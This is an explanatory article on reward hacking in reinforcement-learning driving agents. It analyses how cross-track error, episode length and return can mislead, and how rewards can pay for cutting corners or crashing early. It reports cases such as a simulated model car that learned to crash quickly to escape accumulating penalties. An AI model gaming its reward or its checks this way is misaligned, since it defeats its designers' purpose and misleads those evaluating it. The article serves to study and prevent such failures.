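# Reward hacking in autonomous driving: when low cross-track error and short episodes are signs of danger

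## The driving task, its reward and the two numbers

In autonomous driving, reward hacking means that a driving program raises the score it is trained on in a way that fails or harms its designers' purpose. These programs learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a number called a reward after each one, and shift towards the actions that bring more reward. Designers often reward a program for going fast and staying near a reference path, the line the car should follow. Reviewers then judge it by its average sideways distance from that path, called cross-track error, and by how soon its runs end. Either number can look good even when the car is driving badly. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulators, model cars, racing games and driving benchmarks, and very little from cars on public roads.

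Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and compared five that differed in the steering commands open to them. On two test routes with several turns, at five runs per route, the results were these (the distances are presumably in metres):

| Agent | Average distance from lane centre | Average run length (steps) | Runs that reached the goal |
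|---|---|---|---|
| Fix-21012 | 0.17 | 478 | 50% |
| Dyn-0.5 | 0.19 | 474 | 50% |
| Rel-0.5 | 0.24 | 481 | 50% |
| F-0.5 | 0.31 | 645 | 50% |
| Rel-1.0 | 0.52 | 657 | 0% |

Fix-21012 failed half of its runs, but it would look like the best agent if the table left out success rate, because it kept closest to the lane centre and its runs were within five steps of the shortest. F-0.5 failed just as often, though it strayed nearly twice as far from the centre and drove for a third longer. Delavari and colleagues mark longer episodes as better in their table and advise reading episode length together with the success rate. Someone who takes "short" to mean "fast" would reverse the agents' ranking on episode length.

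A low error and a short run fit at least four different stories:

1. The car drove a clean, fast lap. This does happen: Clement, Poks and Bartocci (2026), in *RoboRacer Arena*, report learned policies that completed ten consecutive laps on a physical 1:10-scale car, at speed settings up to four times the one used in training.
2. The car crashed early. It may have been perfectly centred until then, and the steps it never drove add nothing to its average. In one scenario in *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), an agent whose reward covered only violations lasted 39 steps, because its episode terminated early, while two other agents lasted 80.
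3. The car took a shortcut, by cutting a corner or by following a reference path that itself skims the road edge. A shorter way takes fewer steps, and a brief cut hardly moves an average over hundreds of them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) counts corner cutting as part of an aggressive racing style, and the agents trained towards that style left the track more often than agents on the default reward.
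4. The car stopped on purpose, because its training had made stopping worth more than carrying on. A car parked on the lane centre has no cross-track error at all, and under the rules of the CARLA experiment above, more than ten seconds below 1 km/h ends the run.

The two numbers alone cannot separate these, but a record of how each run ended and how far the car got usually can. Delavari and colleagues do not break down their failed runs by cause, so it is unclear which of the last three, if any, accounts for the missing half.

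### Steps, episodes and return

The agent is the program that drives. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions (a steering angle, a throttle setting) based on its observations (a camera image, its speed, its distance from the lane centre). A step is one round of observing, acting and receiving a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that every CARLA paper it examined that reports a step length uses 0.1 seconds.

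An episode is one run of the task. It ends either by termination, when the car crashes, leaves the track or arrives, or by a time-limit cut-off, when the allowed steps run out. In *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (2021), which simulates a model car, an episode is one lap, or less if the car crashes. CARLA's original driving task ends at a collision or at the goal, and its time limit is the time the shortest route would take at 10 km/h, so a one-kilometre route gets six minutes, or 3,600 steps of 0.1 seconds.

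Training pushes the policy towards a higher return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward at the first step, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model car receives a reward of 1 for every step on the track, and leaving the track ends the episode with no further reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a car that lasts three steps has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. A car that lasts ten steps has a return of about 6.5, and the return of one that stays on forever approaches 10. Each extra step on the track increases the return, but by less than the step before.

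Delavari and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice. With this discount factor, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its face value, and one at the end of a 478-step run counts for less than 1%. Their agents receive a bonus of 200 on arrival, which has a discounted value of less than 2 at the start of such a run. A single well-centred step earns up to 60 for lane position alone. The discounted bonus grows as the agent approaches the goal, but for most of the route it is much smaller than the reward for staying in the middle of the lane.

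### Cross-track error and heading error

Take a chosen point on the car at $(x, y)$, and let $(x_p, y_p)$ be the nearest point of the reference path. Write $\psi_p$ for the direction of the path there and $\psi_v$ for the direction in which the car is pointing. Then

$$e = -(x - x_p)\sin\psi_p + (y - y_p)\cos\psi_p, \qquad \psi_e = \psi_p - \psi_v.$$

The first quantity is the cross-track error, positive when the car is to the left of the path, and its size $|e|$ is the perpendicular distance between the two points. The second is the heading error. *A Comprehensive Survey of PID and Pure Pursuit Control Algorithms* (2024) defines both in this way, except that it treats cross-track error as a plain distance, with no sign. The figure in a results table is normally an average of the sizes,

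$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |e_t|,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the car actually drove. Without the absolute value, a car weaving from side to side could score zero.

The same drive gives different values of $e$ for different reference paths. In *Donkey Simulator*, the simulator for the open-source self-driving model car Donkeycar, the path is the centre of the right-most lane on some tracks and the centre of the whole track on others. Racing work often uses a computed line instead. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, for example, uses the centre line and the track widths to calculate the path that should take the least time. If a track is 10 metres wide and the racing line passes 1 metre from the edge in a bend, a car exactly on that line has an error of zero measured against the racing line and 4 metres measured against the centre.

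Cross-track error also depends on which point on the car is used. Pure pursuit, a standard steering method that aims at a point further along the path, uses the centre of the rear axle. *Design and Implementation of Path Trackers for Ackermann Drive based Vehicles* (2020) measures the error from the front axle for one controller and from the centre of gravity for another. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) uses a point about 0.13 metres ahead of the front axle and measures the offset along the car's sideways axis instead of the path's. These choices can change the result substantially. If a road car with 2.7 metres between its axles points 10 degrees away from a straight path, its rear axle can be exactly on the line while its front axle is 0.47 metres off it. A figure such as "0.1 metres of cross-track error" is therefore incomplete unless the paper names the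 path and the point. Even then, it does not give the gap between the car's bodywork and the edge of the road.

### Two rewards that use distance from the centre

Prakash, Horton and colleagues (2019), in *On the use of Deep Autoencoders for Efficient Embedded Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in the Donkey Car simulator, where the goal is to go as fast as possible while staying on the track. They print the reward as

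$$r = 1 - \frac{|e|}{e_{\max}} \times \text{speed},$$

with $e_{\max}$ a constant that sets the scale. Read literally, this never pays for speed. A centred car earns 1 whether it races or stands still, and away from the centre a faster car earns less. The bracket is probably in the wrong place, and the version that fits the stated goal is

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{|e|}{e_{\max}}\right) \times \text{speed}.$$

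The reward now multiplies speed by a term for closeness to the centre line. It equals the car's full speed on the centre line and falls to zero at the maximum cross-track error. A car halfway to that limit earns as much per step as a centred car going half as fast.

According to MIT AlphaPilot's *Reinforcement Learning Lab*, a teaching exercise built on this simulator, an episode also ends when the car exceeds the cross-track error limit or hits something. The lab's first level has no collisions, so episodes there end only when the car exceeds the limit. Prakash and colleagues trained the agent itself with a second reward, which does not include cross-track error. It gives 1 plus a bonus for throttle while the car is on the track, and subtracts 10 plus a penalty for throttle when the car leaves it.

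Amazon's DeepRacer, a model car and simulator for teaching reinforcement learning, offers a simpler case. AWS, the company's cloud-computing arm, publishes an example reward for following the centre line. With $d$ the distance from the centre and $w$ the width of the track, it is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le 0.1w \\ 0.5 & 0.1w < d \le 0.25w \\ 0.1 & 0.25w < d \le 0.5w \\ 0.001 & \text{beyond that.} \end{cases}$$

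The edge of the track is half the track width from the centre, so the last line applies to a car whose measured point has left the track. The car earns the full reward anywhere in the middle fifth of the track, so it can weave within that strip without losing reward. Another published example discourages weaving by cutting the reward by a fifth whenever the steering angle exceeds 15 degrees.

The centre-line reward does not include speed. A car that completes a centred lap in 300 steps collects 300 points before discounting, while one that takes 150 steps collects 150. Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS suggests adding a reward for speeding up on straighter stretches. The Donkey Car reward, with its bracket moved, does not favour slow laps in this way. One reward can therefore encourage the same short episode that the other discourages, so readers need to know which reward produced a run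 to interpret its length.

### Proxy metrics, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Cross-track error came to learned driving from the engineering of steering controllers, where minimising it makes sense because the controller only has to follow a path that someone else has chosen. It is also practical for a learning agent, since a simulator knows where the car and the path are and can calculate the error with very little computation. The error varies continuously, so a slightly better position earns a slightly better reward. It is also available at every step, whereas a collision penalty gives the agent no information until the car hits something. The Donkey simulator sends out the error about 20 times a second, though only in training. Episode length takes even less computation, since the simulator counts the steps anyway, and the running total is available throughout.

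These conveniences have made the use of distance from the path close to universal. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA and found deviation from the lane centre among the most frequent reward terms, along with collision penalties and speed control. Papers in the survey also use deviation to end episodes, typically past 2 or 3 metres, and to evaluate the trained agent. The same quantity can therefore affect training, determine which steps are recorded and measure the result, so a fault in it goes uncorrected at all three stages. The survey also lists completion time as a common measure of efficiency, and some papers report episode length.

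Each number is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, here safe and timely driving. A proxy can work well as long as nobody optimises for it. Among human drivers, keeping to the lane probably does go with driving safely. That link may not hold for an agent trained to keep to the lane, because training searches for any behaviour that lowers the error, including behaviour no human driver would think of. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is a rule of thumb, and researchers are trying to establish formally when it holds.

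Reward hacking occurs when an agent's measured reward goes up while it gets worse at what the reward was meant to encourage. A crash is reward hacking if the agent crashes because the reward makes crashing worth more than driving on, but not if it crashes because it hasn't yet learned to steer, even though both crashes look the same.

The CARLA experiment shows how hard it can be to identify reward hacking from a results table. On the routes with a single turn, Dyn-0.5 had the lowest lane deviation of the five agents (0.07) and the highest return (53,974), but reached the goal in only 25% of its runs. F-0.5 had a deviation of 0.09 and a return of 45,105, and reached the goal in 75%. The arrival bonus of 200 is less than half a percent of either return, so ranking the agents by return gives almost no information about which ones reached the goal. Return is a failed proxy for reaching the goal,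 but this isn't yet evidence of reward hacking, because nothing in the results shows that Dyn-0.5 had learned to miss the goal for the sake of the reward.

Lap time can mislead in the same way. In *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a baseline agent for a simulated racing car recorded slightly lower lap times than its rival at a top speed of 6 metres per second. But it finished fewer than a quarter of its laps on three of the four tracks, while the rival finished more than three quarters on every track. Only completed laps have a lap time, so the baseline's lower times did not reflect its failures.

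## Working out when a reward for speed and path-following pays for cutting corners

Cutting corners may earn an agent more reward under the function its designers wrote. A car's tyres can grip at a higher speed on a wide arc than on a tight one, so a car that leaves the lane centre to widen its arc may gain more from the speed term of its reward than it loses from the path term. Whether it does depends on the shape of the bend, the weights in the reward and how rewards add up over a lap, and simple geometry and arithmetic are enough to work it out.

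In a race, using the full width of the track is good driving unless it leaves too little room for error. On a public road, the same line can take the car into the oncoming lane or onto the verge. The experiments below all come from racing, so they show what rewards for speed and path-following encourage, but they don't measure how often road cars cut corners.

### How much speed a wider arc allows

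A car travelling at speed $v$ on an arc of radius $R$ needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$. If the tyres can supply at most $a$, the highest speed on that arc is $\sqrt{aR}$.

Take a bend that turns through an angle $\varphi$ between two straights. Let $R_i$ and $R_o$ be its inner and outer usable radii, the smallest and largest at which the middle of the car can travel while the bodywork stays on the track. The widest arc starts at the outside edge before the bend, touches the inside edge halfway round and runs back out to the outside edge. Its centre lies some distance $d$ behind the centre of the bend. Touching the inside edge requires $R - d = R_i$, and touching the outer edges of both straights requires $R = R_o + d\cos(\varphi/2)$. Eliminating $d$ gives

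$$R = R_i + \frac{R_o - R_i}{1 - \cos(\varphi/2)}.$$

In a right-angled bend with $R_i = 10$ m and $R_o = 12$ m, the centre line has a radius of 11 m and the widest arc has a radius of about 16.8 m. At 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, taking the widest arc raises the top speed through the bend from 6.6 to 8.2 m/s. The gain is larger in gentle bends because the car can nearly straighten them. With the same radii and a 30-degree turn, the widest arc has a radius of 69 m. In a 180-degree hairpin, its radius is only 12 m, which raises the top speed by 0.3 m/s.

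The car on the widest arc of the right-angled bend stays within 1 m of the centre line and is about 0.65 m from it on average. If such bends make up a tenth of a lap and the car is centred everywhere else, its average cross-track error for the lap is less than 0.07 m.

The danger is much larger than that figure suggests. The car on the widest arc has no edge clearance at three points, and it carries 53% more kinetic energy than the centred car. If grip drops by a tenth halfway round and neither car slows down, the centred car drifts about 0.36 m wide but stays on the track, while the other car ends up about 0.55 m over the edge.

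### What the reward pays at each step

According to *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, the most common reward in learned racing is some version of speed along the track minus distance from the centre line. Its own version, with the weights it used, is

$$r = 0.04\,\frac{v\cos\psi_e}{v_{\max}} - 0.004\,\frac{|e|}{w},$$

where $w$ is the width of the track. Put the bend above into this formula, with a top speed of 10 m/s and a usable width of 2 m. The extra speed is worth about 0.006 per step, and the penalty for leaving the centre line is at most 0.002. The car on the wide arc also points up to 17 degrees away from the direction of the centre line, which reduces the gain to 0.005 at worst. Averaged over the arc, the car earns 0.031 per step, against 0.027 for a car that stays in the middle.

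Other published rewards give different results for the same bend. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists several from an earlier paper on race driving, and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, used a version with a much heavier path penalty. The table applies each formula to the two lines, with distances in metres. Figures can be compared only within a row.

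| Reward per step | Centre line | Widest arc |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Signal Design*: the formula above | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Evans: scaled speed along the path − distance | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Donkey Car reward with its bracket moved, limit of 2 m | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Speed × (cosine of heading error − distance) | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| The same, but counting only distance beyond half the road width | 6.6 | 8.1 |

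The last two rows differ only in a margin that makes the whole road free of penalty, and that margin reverses which line the reward favours. The Donkey Car reward also switches to favouring the wide arc once its limit exceeds about 3.4 m. A reviewer therefore needs to know a reward's constants as well as its form to tell which line it favours. A reward that strongly favours the centre line can also produce an agent that stays close to it at the expense of everything else.

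*RLPP* (2025), a method for racing model cars, adds a reward for progress to one for speed and multiplies its penalties for errors in distance and heading by that sum. A fast car therefore loses more reward than a slow one for the same error. Cutting the bend above still yields more reward than following the path as long as the penalties take away less than about a fifth of the positive reward.

### From a better step to a better lap

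A higher reward per step does not guarantee a higher return. Speed multiplied by the length of a step is distance, so without discounting, a reward proportional to speed adds up to a total roughly proportional to the distance driven, and a fast lap earns more per step but over fewer steps.

In the example, the wide arc replaces 27 m of centre line, including a short stretch of straight at either end. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds and each car holds its cornering speed throughout, the centred car takes 41 steps and collects a total reward of 1.08, while the car on the wide arc takes 32 steps and collects 1.00. Cutting the corner raises the reward per step by a sixth but lowers the total.

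Discounting can reverse this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving the bend eight steps sooner makes everything after it count about 9% more. That outweighs the loss if the car drives at least 23 more steps, or if the lap ends there with a bonus of 1, as it does in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*. A time limit has a similar effect when the episode continues past the finish line. The car then uses the eight saved steps to drive further, which adds about 0.22 in total reward, more than the 0.08 it lost in the bend.

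A penalty at every step also rewards speed, because a faster car takes fewer steps. This effect is small in the reward above. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) used an explicit penalty in *Race to Recovery*, where a controller trained to bring a skidding car back under control loses 0.01 at every step until it succeeds.

These incentives can be strong enough to stop an agent from braking at all. Evans trained agents in a simulator with the velocity reward from the second row of the table and varied the highest speed they could choose. They drove close to that speed almost everywhere:

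| Highest speed allowed (m/s) | Average speed (m/s) | Lap time (s) | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.79 | 63.3 | 92% |
| 5 | 4.84 | 50.0 | 66% |
| 6 | 5.80 | 41.9 | 38% |

At 7 and 8 m/s the agents completed 4% and 2% of their laps. Evans found that crashes did not reliably teach the agents to slow down, even though a crash stops an agent from earning more reward and adds a penalty. This does not show that the reward made crashing worthwhile. The agents may have failed to learn when to brake, and Evans found that they raced much better when a formula based on tyre friction set the speed and they only had to steer.

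When both were limited to 5 m/s, the agents' completed laps were nearly two seconds faster than those of a conventional controller following the racing line, although the agents drove about 10 m further. They saved time by sliding through bends, which Evans regarded as exploiting the simulator and impractical on a physical car. That judgement looks too general, because Ilie and colleagues later trained a policy that learned to drift in simulation, adapted it to recover from skids and ran it successfully on a physical 1:10-scale car.

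### Why a progress reward pays for the shorter way

A progress reward pays for distance gained along the reference path. It resembles a velocity reward, and Ilie and colleagues describe maximising progress per step as equivalent to maximising speed along the centre line. In a bend, however, "speed along the centre line" can mean two things. If $\kappa$ is the curvature of the path (one divided by its radius, positive for a left-hand bend), the rate of progress is

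$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{v\cos\psi_e}{1 - \kappa e}.$$

The velocity reward includes only the numerator of this fraction. The denominator accounts for the shorter path on the inside of a bend. If the centre line has a radius of 11 m and the car drives 1 m inside it, each metre driven counts as 1.1 metres of progress. The two measures for the right-angled bend are as follows.

| Line through the bend | Car's speed (m/s) | Speed in the direction of the path (m/s) | Progress along the centre line (m/s) |
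|---|---|---|---|
| Inside edge, radius 10 m | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre line, radius 11 m | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Outside edge, radius 12 m | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Widest arc, radius 16.8 m | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.4 |

Both rewards are highest on the widest arc. Where the car lacks the room or the skill for that arc, the velocity reward is higher along the outside edge, where the car can go faster, while the progress reward is higher along the inside edge, where the distance is shorter.

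To isolate the choice of path, Evans fixed the speed at 2 m/s. On one track, the progress-rewarded agent consistently cut corners, driving 92.0 m per lap at an average of 0.16 m from the centre line. The velocity-rewarded agent drove 94.5 m per lap and averaged 0.07 m from the line. At a fixed speed, cutting corners still brings quicker progress, which raises the progress reward but not the velocity reward.

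The same effect appears at full racing speed. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained an agent rewarded for progress in a detailed simulation of a Lexus racing car. It lapped in 96.6 seconds, beating a professional driver's best of 98.4, partly by driving nearer the inside edge. It slowed down more than the driver in the corners but made up for it by covering less distance.

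That line was still not the best available. When Subosits and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the human driver's average path, the agent's average lap time fell from 96.69 to 96.42 seconds. A path penalty can therefore make an agent faster if the path is good. The result also shows a limit of the arithmetic in this section. We can use it to identify the behaviour that a reward favours, but training may settle on behaviour that gets less reward.

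Agents can also learn to take the widest arc through a corner without being given a path to follow. In *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (Bári and Palkovics, 2025), an agent trained on a progress reward with no term for cross-track error learned to approach a corner from the outside, touch the inside and run wide again. It needed about 10 million steps to complete its first lap, and about 100 times as many to drive like a professional. *End2Race* (2025) reports that a learned policy also moved from the inside of a curve to the outside to keep its speed.

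Over a whole lap, an undiscounted progress reward is the same for fast and slow driving, because every completed lap covers the same length of centre line. In Evans's experiments, each completed lap earned 100 points, and lap times stayed flat throughout training. Bári and Palkovics derived this reward from the display that shows racing drivers how much time they have gained or lost against a reference lap. If the reference lap runs at a constant speed, the time gained in one step is the distance covered divided by that speed, minus the length of the step. They kept the distance and dropped the constant step length. If they had kept it, the rewards over a lap would sum to the reference time minus the lap time, and a faster lap would always earn more.

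Without it, driving faster again increases the total reward only through discounting or a time limit. Ilie and colleagues let each racing episode run for up to 4,096 steps of 0.01 seconds, about 41 seconds, regardless of where the finish line is, so a faster car covers more track before the cut-off. Some designers add penalties for leaving the track or touching the walls, as in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024). These penalties affect whether driving close to the edges increases the total reward.

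### One reward with two reference paths

*Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* tested the effect of the reference path directly. Its simulated 1/10-scale car drove on a track with three or four obstacles, each 0.6 m square, in random positions. Six agents received 1 for completing a lap and −1 for crashing. Five of them also received a reward at each step: a velocity or progress reward, measured along either the centre line or the line of minimum curvature, or a penalty for steering. A seventh planner used a conventional method that steers into the largest gap. All seven drove 1,000 test laps each.

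| Planner | Average lap time (s) | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity reward, minimum-curvature line | 8.8 | 94.3% |
| Velocity reward, centre line | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| Gap-following method, untrained | 9.8 | 84.0% |
| Progress reward, minimum-curvature line | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Progress reward, centre line | 10.0 | 95.8% |
| Steering penalty | 10.2 | 97.0% |
| Completion and crash rewards only | 11.1 | 99.8% |

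(The paper's prose credits the 99.9% to a progress reward. The figures here follow its table of results.)

With the velocity reward, the minimum-curvature line produced the fastest laps and the lowest completion rate of any trained agent. Compared with the centre line, it saved 0.6 seconds per lap but raised the number of failed laps from 1 to 57. Which agent is better depends on the penalty for a failure. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) follows a competition rule that adds 5 seconds to the lap time for each crash and returns the car to the centre line. With that penalty, the minimum-curvature agent is still faster, averaging about 9.1 seconds per lap. The centre-line agent does better once the penalty exceeds about 11 seconds, as it surely would for a crash on a road.

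The experiment can't confirm that the 57 failures happened because the line runs close to the edge, which leaves the car less room to dodge an obstacle. It reports neither the causes of the failures nor the cars' edge clearance. With the progress reward, moving from the centre line to the minimum-curvature line instead reduced failures from 42 to 17, so the choice of line alone can't account for both results.

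The experiment also doesn't test the corner calculation above. A conventional path follower set the speed and the basic steering command for every trained agent, and the neural network could only alter the steering. The follower already tracked the minimum-curvature line, so the agent rewarded for following that line probably had less incentive to counter the follower's steering, which could explain much of its speed. The simulator also used a simple vehicle model in which tyres don't slide, so wider arcs brought no advantage in grip. The table gives only one result per reward and doesn't show how much results varied between training runs. In Evans's later work, ten runs with the same reward on the same track ended with average progress anywhere from about 25% to 95%.

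### Low error on a line that leaves no room

Whatever caused those crashes, cross-track error can rank cars in the wrong order for safety when the reference path is a minimum-curvature line. If the reference path through the right-angled bend is the widest arc, a car exactly on it has no error but also no clearance from the track edge at three points. A car in the middle of the track has an error of up to 1 m, but it has 1 m of clearance on both sides.

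*Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference the line of least curvature that keeps the middle of the car at least half a car's width from the track boundary. Where the line reaches that limit, the side of the car is level with the edge of the track. The reward for following the line is $1/(1+l^2)$, where $l$ is the distance from it in metres, so in those places the reward is highest when the car is at the very edge. A car that moves half a metre inwards for safety loses a fifth of that reward.

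Evans's agents show how much the choice of line affects the reported error. Two agents received the same velocity reward at a constant speed, one with the centre line as its reference and the other with the racing line. Evans added up each car's distance from both lines over every step of a lap:

| Agent's reference path | Total distance from centre line (m) | Total distance from racing line (m) |
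|---|---|---|
| Centre line | 51 | 199 |
| Racing line | 174 | 68 |

Each agent looks accurate against its own line and two to four times worse against the other.

### Racing results that report speed and failures together

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report enough to compare speed with safety. In the physical tests by Clement and colleagues, the policy with the faster best clean lap (11.32 seconds, against 12.16) crashed after nine laps at a speed setting of 3 m/s, eight at 4 m/s and three at 5 m/s. The slower policy completed ten laps at every setting up to 6 m/s.

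*Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) compares five controllers whose times differ by less than 3%. The fastest took 39.5 seconds and averaged 1.2 collisions, while the slowest took 40.6 seconds and averaged 0.2. The other three follow the same pattern, with faster controllers colliding more, but each average comes from only five laps and a handful of collisions. Four of the controllers learned by imitating the fifth, and none learned by maximising a reward, so a link between speed and collisions is not in itself evidence of reward hacking.

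Leng and colleagues measured how often a simulated racing car exceeded its limits for stable handling. When they removed the part of their training method that discourages this, the lap time on one track fell from 53.9 to 46.1 seconds. The rate at which the car exceeded the limit on sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, nearly doubled. These violations signal a possible loss of control, but many end harmlessly.

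*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) describes racing an agent rewarded for progress, on a physical model car, against a conventional controller and an expert human driver. It reports lap times alongside a measure of how far and for how long the car went over the track edge.

| Driver | Average lap (s) | Off-track measure per lap (metre-seconds) |
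|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 5.77 | 0.0022 |
| Conventional controller | 5.80 | 0.0008 |
| Human expert | 5.94 | 0.0197 |

The agent was slightly faster than the controller and went over the edge of the track more than twice as much. Training it with more variation in tyre friction made it slower and kept it closer to the track. But the human was the slowest and by far the worst at staying on the track, possibly because the surface was more slippery than the ones used in competitions. One of the standard learning algorithms that Leng and colleagues compared with their full method was also slower, by about ten seconds per lap, and exceeded the sideslip limit more often.

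## Setting how an episode ends so that crashing early does not pay

A car that takes every corner at the limit of its grip will sometimes crash, and in most driving simulators a crash ends the episode. The agent receives a crash penalty and loses any later rewards, but it also avoids any later penalties. If the later penalties would exceed the later rewards by more than the crash penalty, the agent gets the most reward by crashing immediately.

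### When a crash costs less than driving on

Suppose the agent loses $c$ at every step, for being off-centre or simply for taking time, and has $N$ steps left. With discount factor $\gamma$, driving to the end costs $c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}c$. A crash now costs $P$. Crashing gives the higher return when

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} > P.$$

Without discounting, the left-hand side is simply $cN$.

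With a crash penalty of $P = 10$, a per-step penalty of $c = 0.1$ and $N = 200$ steps left, the undiscounted penalty for driving on is 20, so the agent does better by crashing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for driving on falls to about 8.7, so the agent does better by continuing. The two options are equal at $\gamma \approx 0.992$, so a designer who raised $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.995 to make the agent look further ahead would also make crashing the better option.

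The formula assumes that the agent can reach the end of the run. Early in training it usually can't, so it can only crash now or crash slightly later. Waiting one step brings a total penalty of $c + \gamma P$, compared with $P$ for crashing now, so the immediate crash is better when $c > (1-\gamma)P$. Without discounting, any penalty per step favours the earliest possible crash. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $P = 10$, the threshold is 0.1, which equals the penalty in the example, so an agent that is bound to crash gains nothing by staying on the road longer. An agent can therefore learn to crash early before it has learned to finish, even where finishing would bring the higher return.

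$P$ should be the smallest penalty the agent can take to end the episode early, which may not be the penalty for a collision. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists a published CARLA reward that subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second, 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. Either event ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 50 seconds. A moving car also earns a reward for speed, worth 5 per tenth of a second at 5 m/s, which is far larger than the time penalty. But a car stuck behind stationary traffic earns nothing. The agent makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, with $\gamma = 0.99$ per decision, so waiting out the full 50 seconds brings a discounted penalty of about 28.6. The penalty for a collision is only 10, and the penalty for swerving out of the lane is 1, which is less than the penalty for waiting for three decisions.

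Other termination rules can also give the agent a reason to end an episode early. Delavari and colleagues list a less common one in CARLA papers, which ends the episode after the agent accumulates large negative rewards. This saves computing time on hopeless runs, but it also caps the agent's losses. If the rule ended a run at a total of −5 with no further penalty, the agent would lose less by reaching that total quickly than by crashing at −10.

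### The model car that learned to crash

*Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the University of Minho in Portugal. The team trained a simulated model car to follow the track of a national robotics championship using a camera. At each step, their first reward function subtracted a penalty proportional to the car's distance from the lane centre. Leaving the track brought a penalty of 10 and ended the episode. The agent learned to crash as quickly as it could, because that penalty was smaller than the ones it would accumulate by driving off-centre. The team then added a reward for speed, and later agents learned to drive.

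A car parked exactly on the lane centre would have received no penalty, so crashing was not the best policy available. Fernandes and colleagues describe parking as a second fault, which the speed reward prevents. For an agent that could not yet hold the centre, crashing was probably the least penalised behaviour within reach. They used $\gamma = 0.99$, which limits the total discounted penalty for driving on to 100 times the average penalty per step. For an agent able to finish, crashing would therefore have given a higher return only if that average exceeded 0.1, and they do not report the average.

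The paper is a design report that explains why the team changed the reward but gives no crash rates or run lengths for the first version, so it shows that the fault occurs in practice but not how often. With the speed reward, the trained car completed five test runs of 2,048 steps on a simplified track without crashing. Training failed on the full track, which has pedestrian crossings and parking spaces, and the team did not get as far as testing a physical car.

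### Keeping rewards above zero

One safeguard is to keep every reward at or above zero, so that the agent cannot avoid negative rewards by crashing. highway-env, an open-source set of driving simulations, forbids negative rewards in most of its tasks. According to its documentation page *Rewards*, an agent may otherwise cause a collision to end the episode if it finds no way of driving that avoids a negative return. The usual reward combines speed with a collision penalty and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

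If the car earns a positive reward at each step, a crash that ends the episode forfeits all the reward it would have earned afterward. At 0.8 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted loss is about 69 with 200 steps left but about 4 with five steps left, so the deterrent weakens as the episode nears its end. Designers can also end episodes at other infractions that the reward had failed to discourage, so that those forfeit future reward too.

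The page also justifies the rescaling by claiming that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That holds only when the agent can't affect the length of the episode. Adding 0.2 to each step's reward in the worked example turns a loss of 0.1 per step into a gain of 0.1, so the undiscounted agent now maximizes its return by driving on instead of crashing. If the claim were true of driving, negative rewards would do no harm and the ban on them would be unnecessary.

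*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent that always chooses optimally. Such an agent avoids any action certain to end its existence if rewards are non-negative, but seeks one out if they are negative. The state after the end implicitly has a value of zero, which doesn't change when a designer raises or lowers all the other rewards by the same amount.

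Bans on negative rewards tend to have exceptions. In highway-env's parking task, the reward at every step is minus the distance to the target space, so the early-crash condition applies in full if a collision ends the run. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, from the documentation of the MetaDrive driving simulator, describes an option that raises negative rewards to zero, which is on by default for driving in recorded traffic scenes. But the code applies the penalties for crashes and for touching solid lane lines after that step, so a car on a solid line still loses 1 per step, while a car that leaves the road loses 5 once. Raising negative rewards to zero also means that a slightly bad position and a very bad one can earn the same zero, so the agent gets no signal to move from the worse one to the better one.

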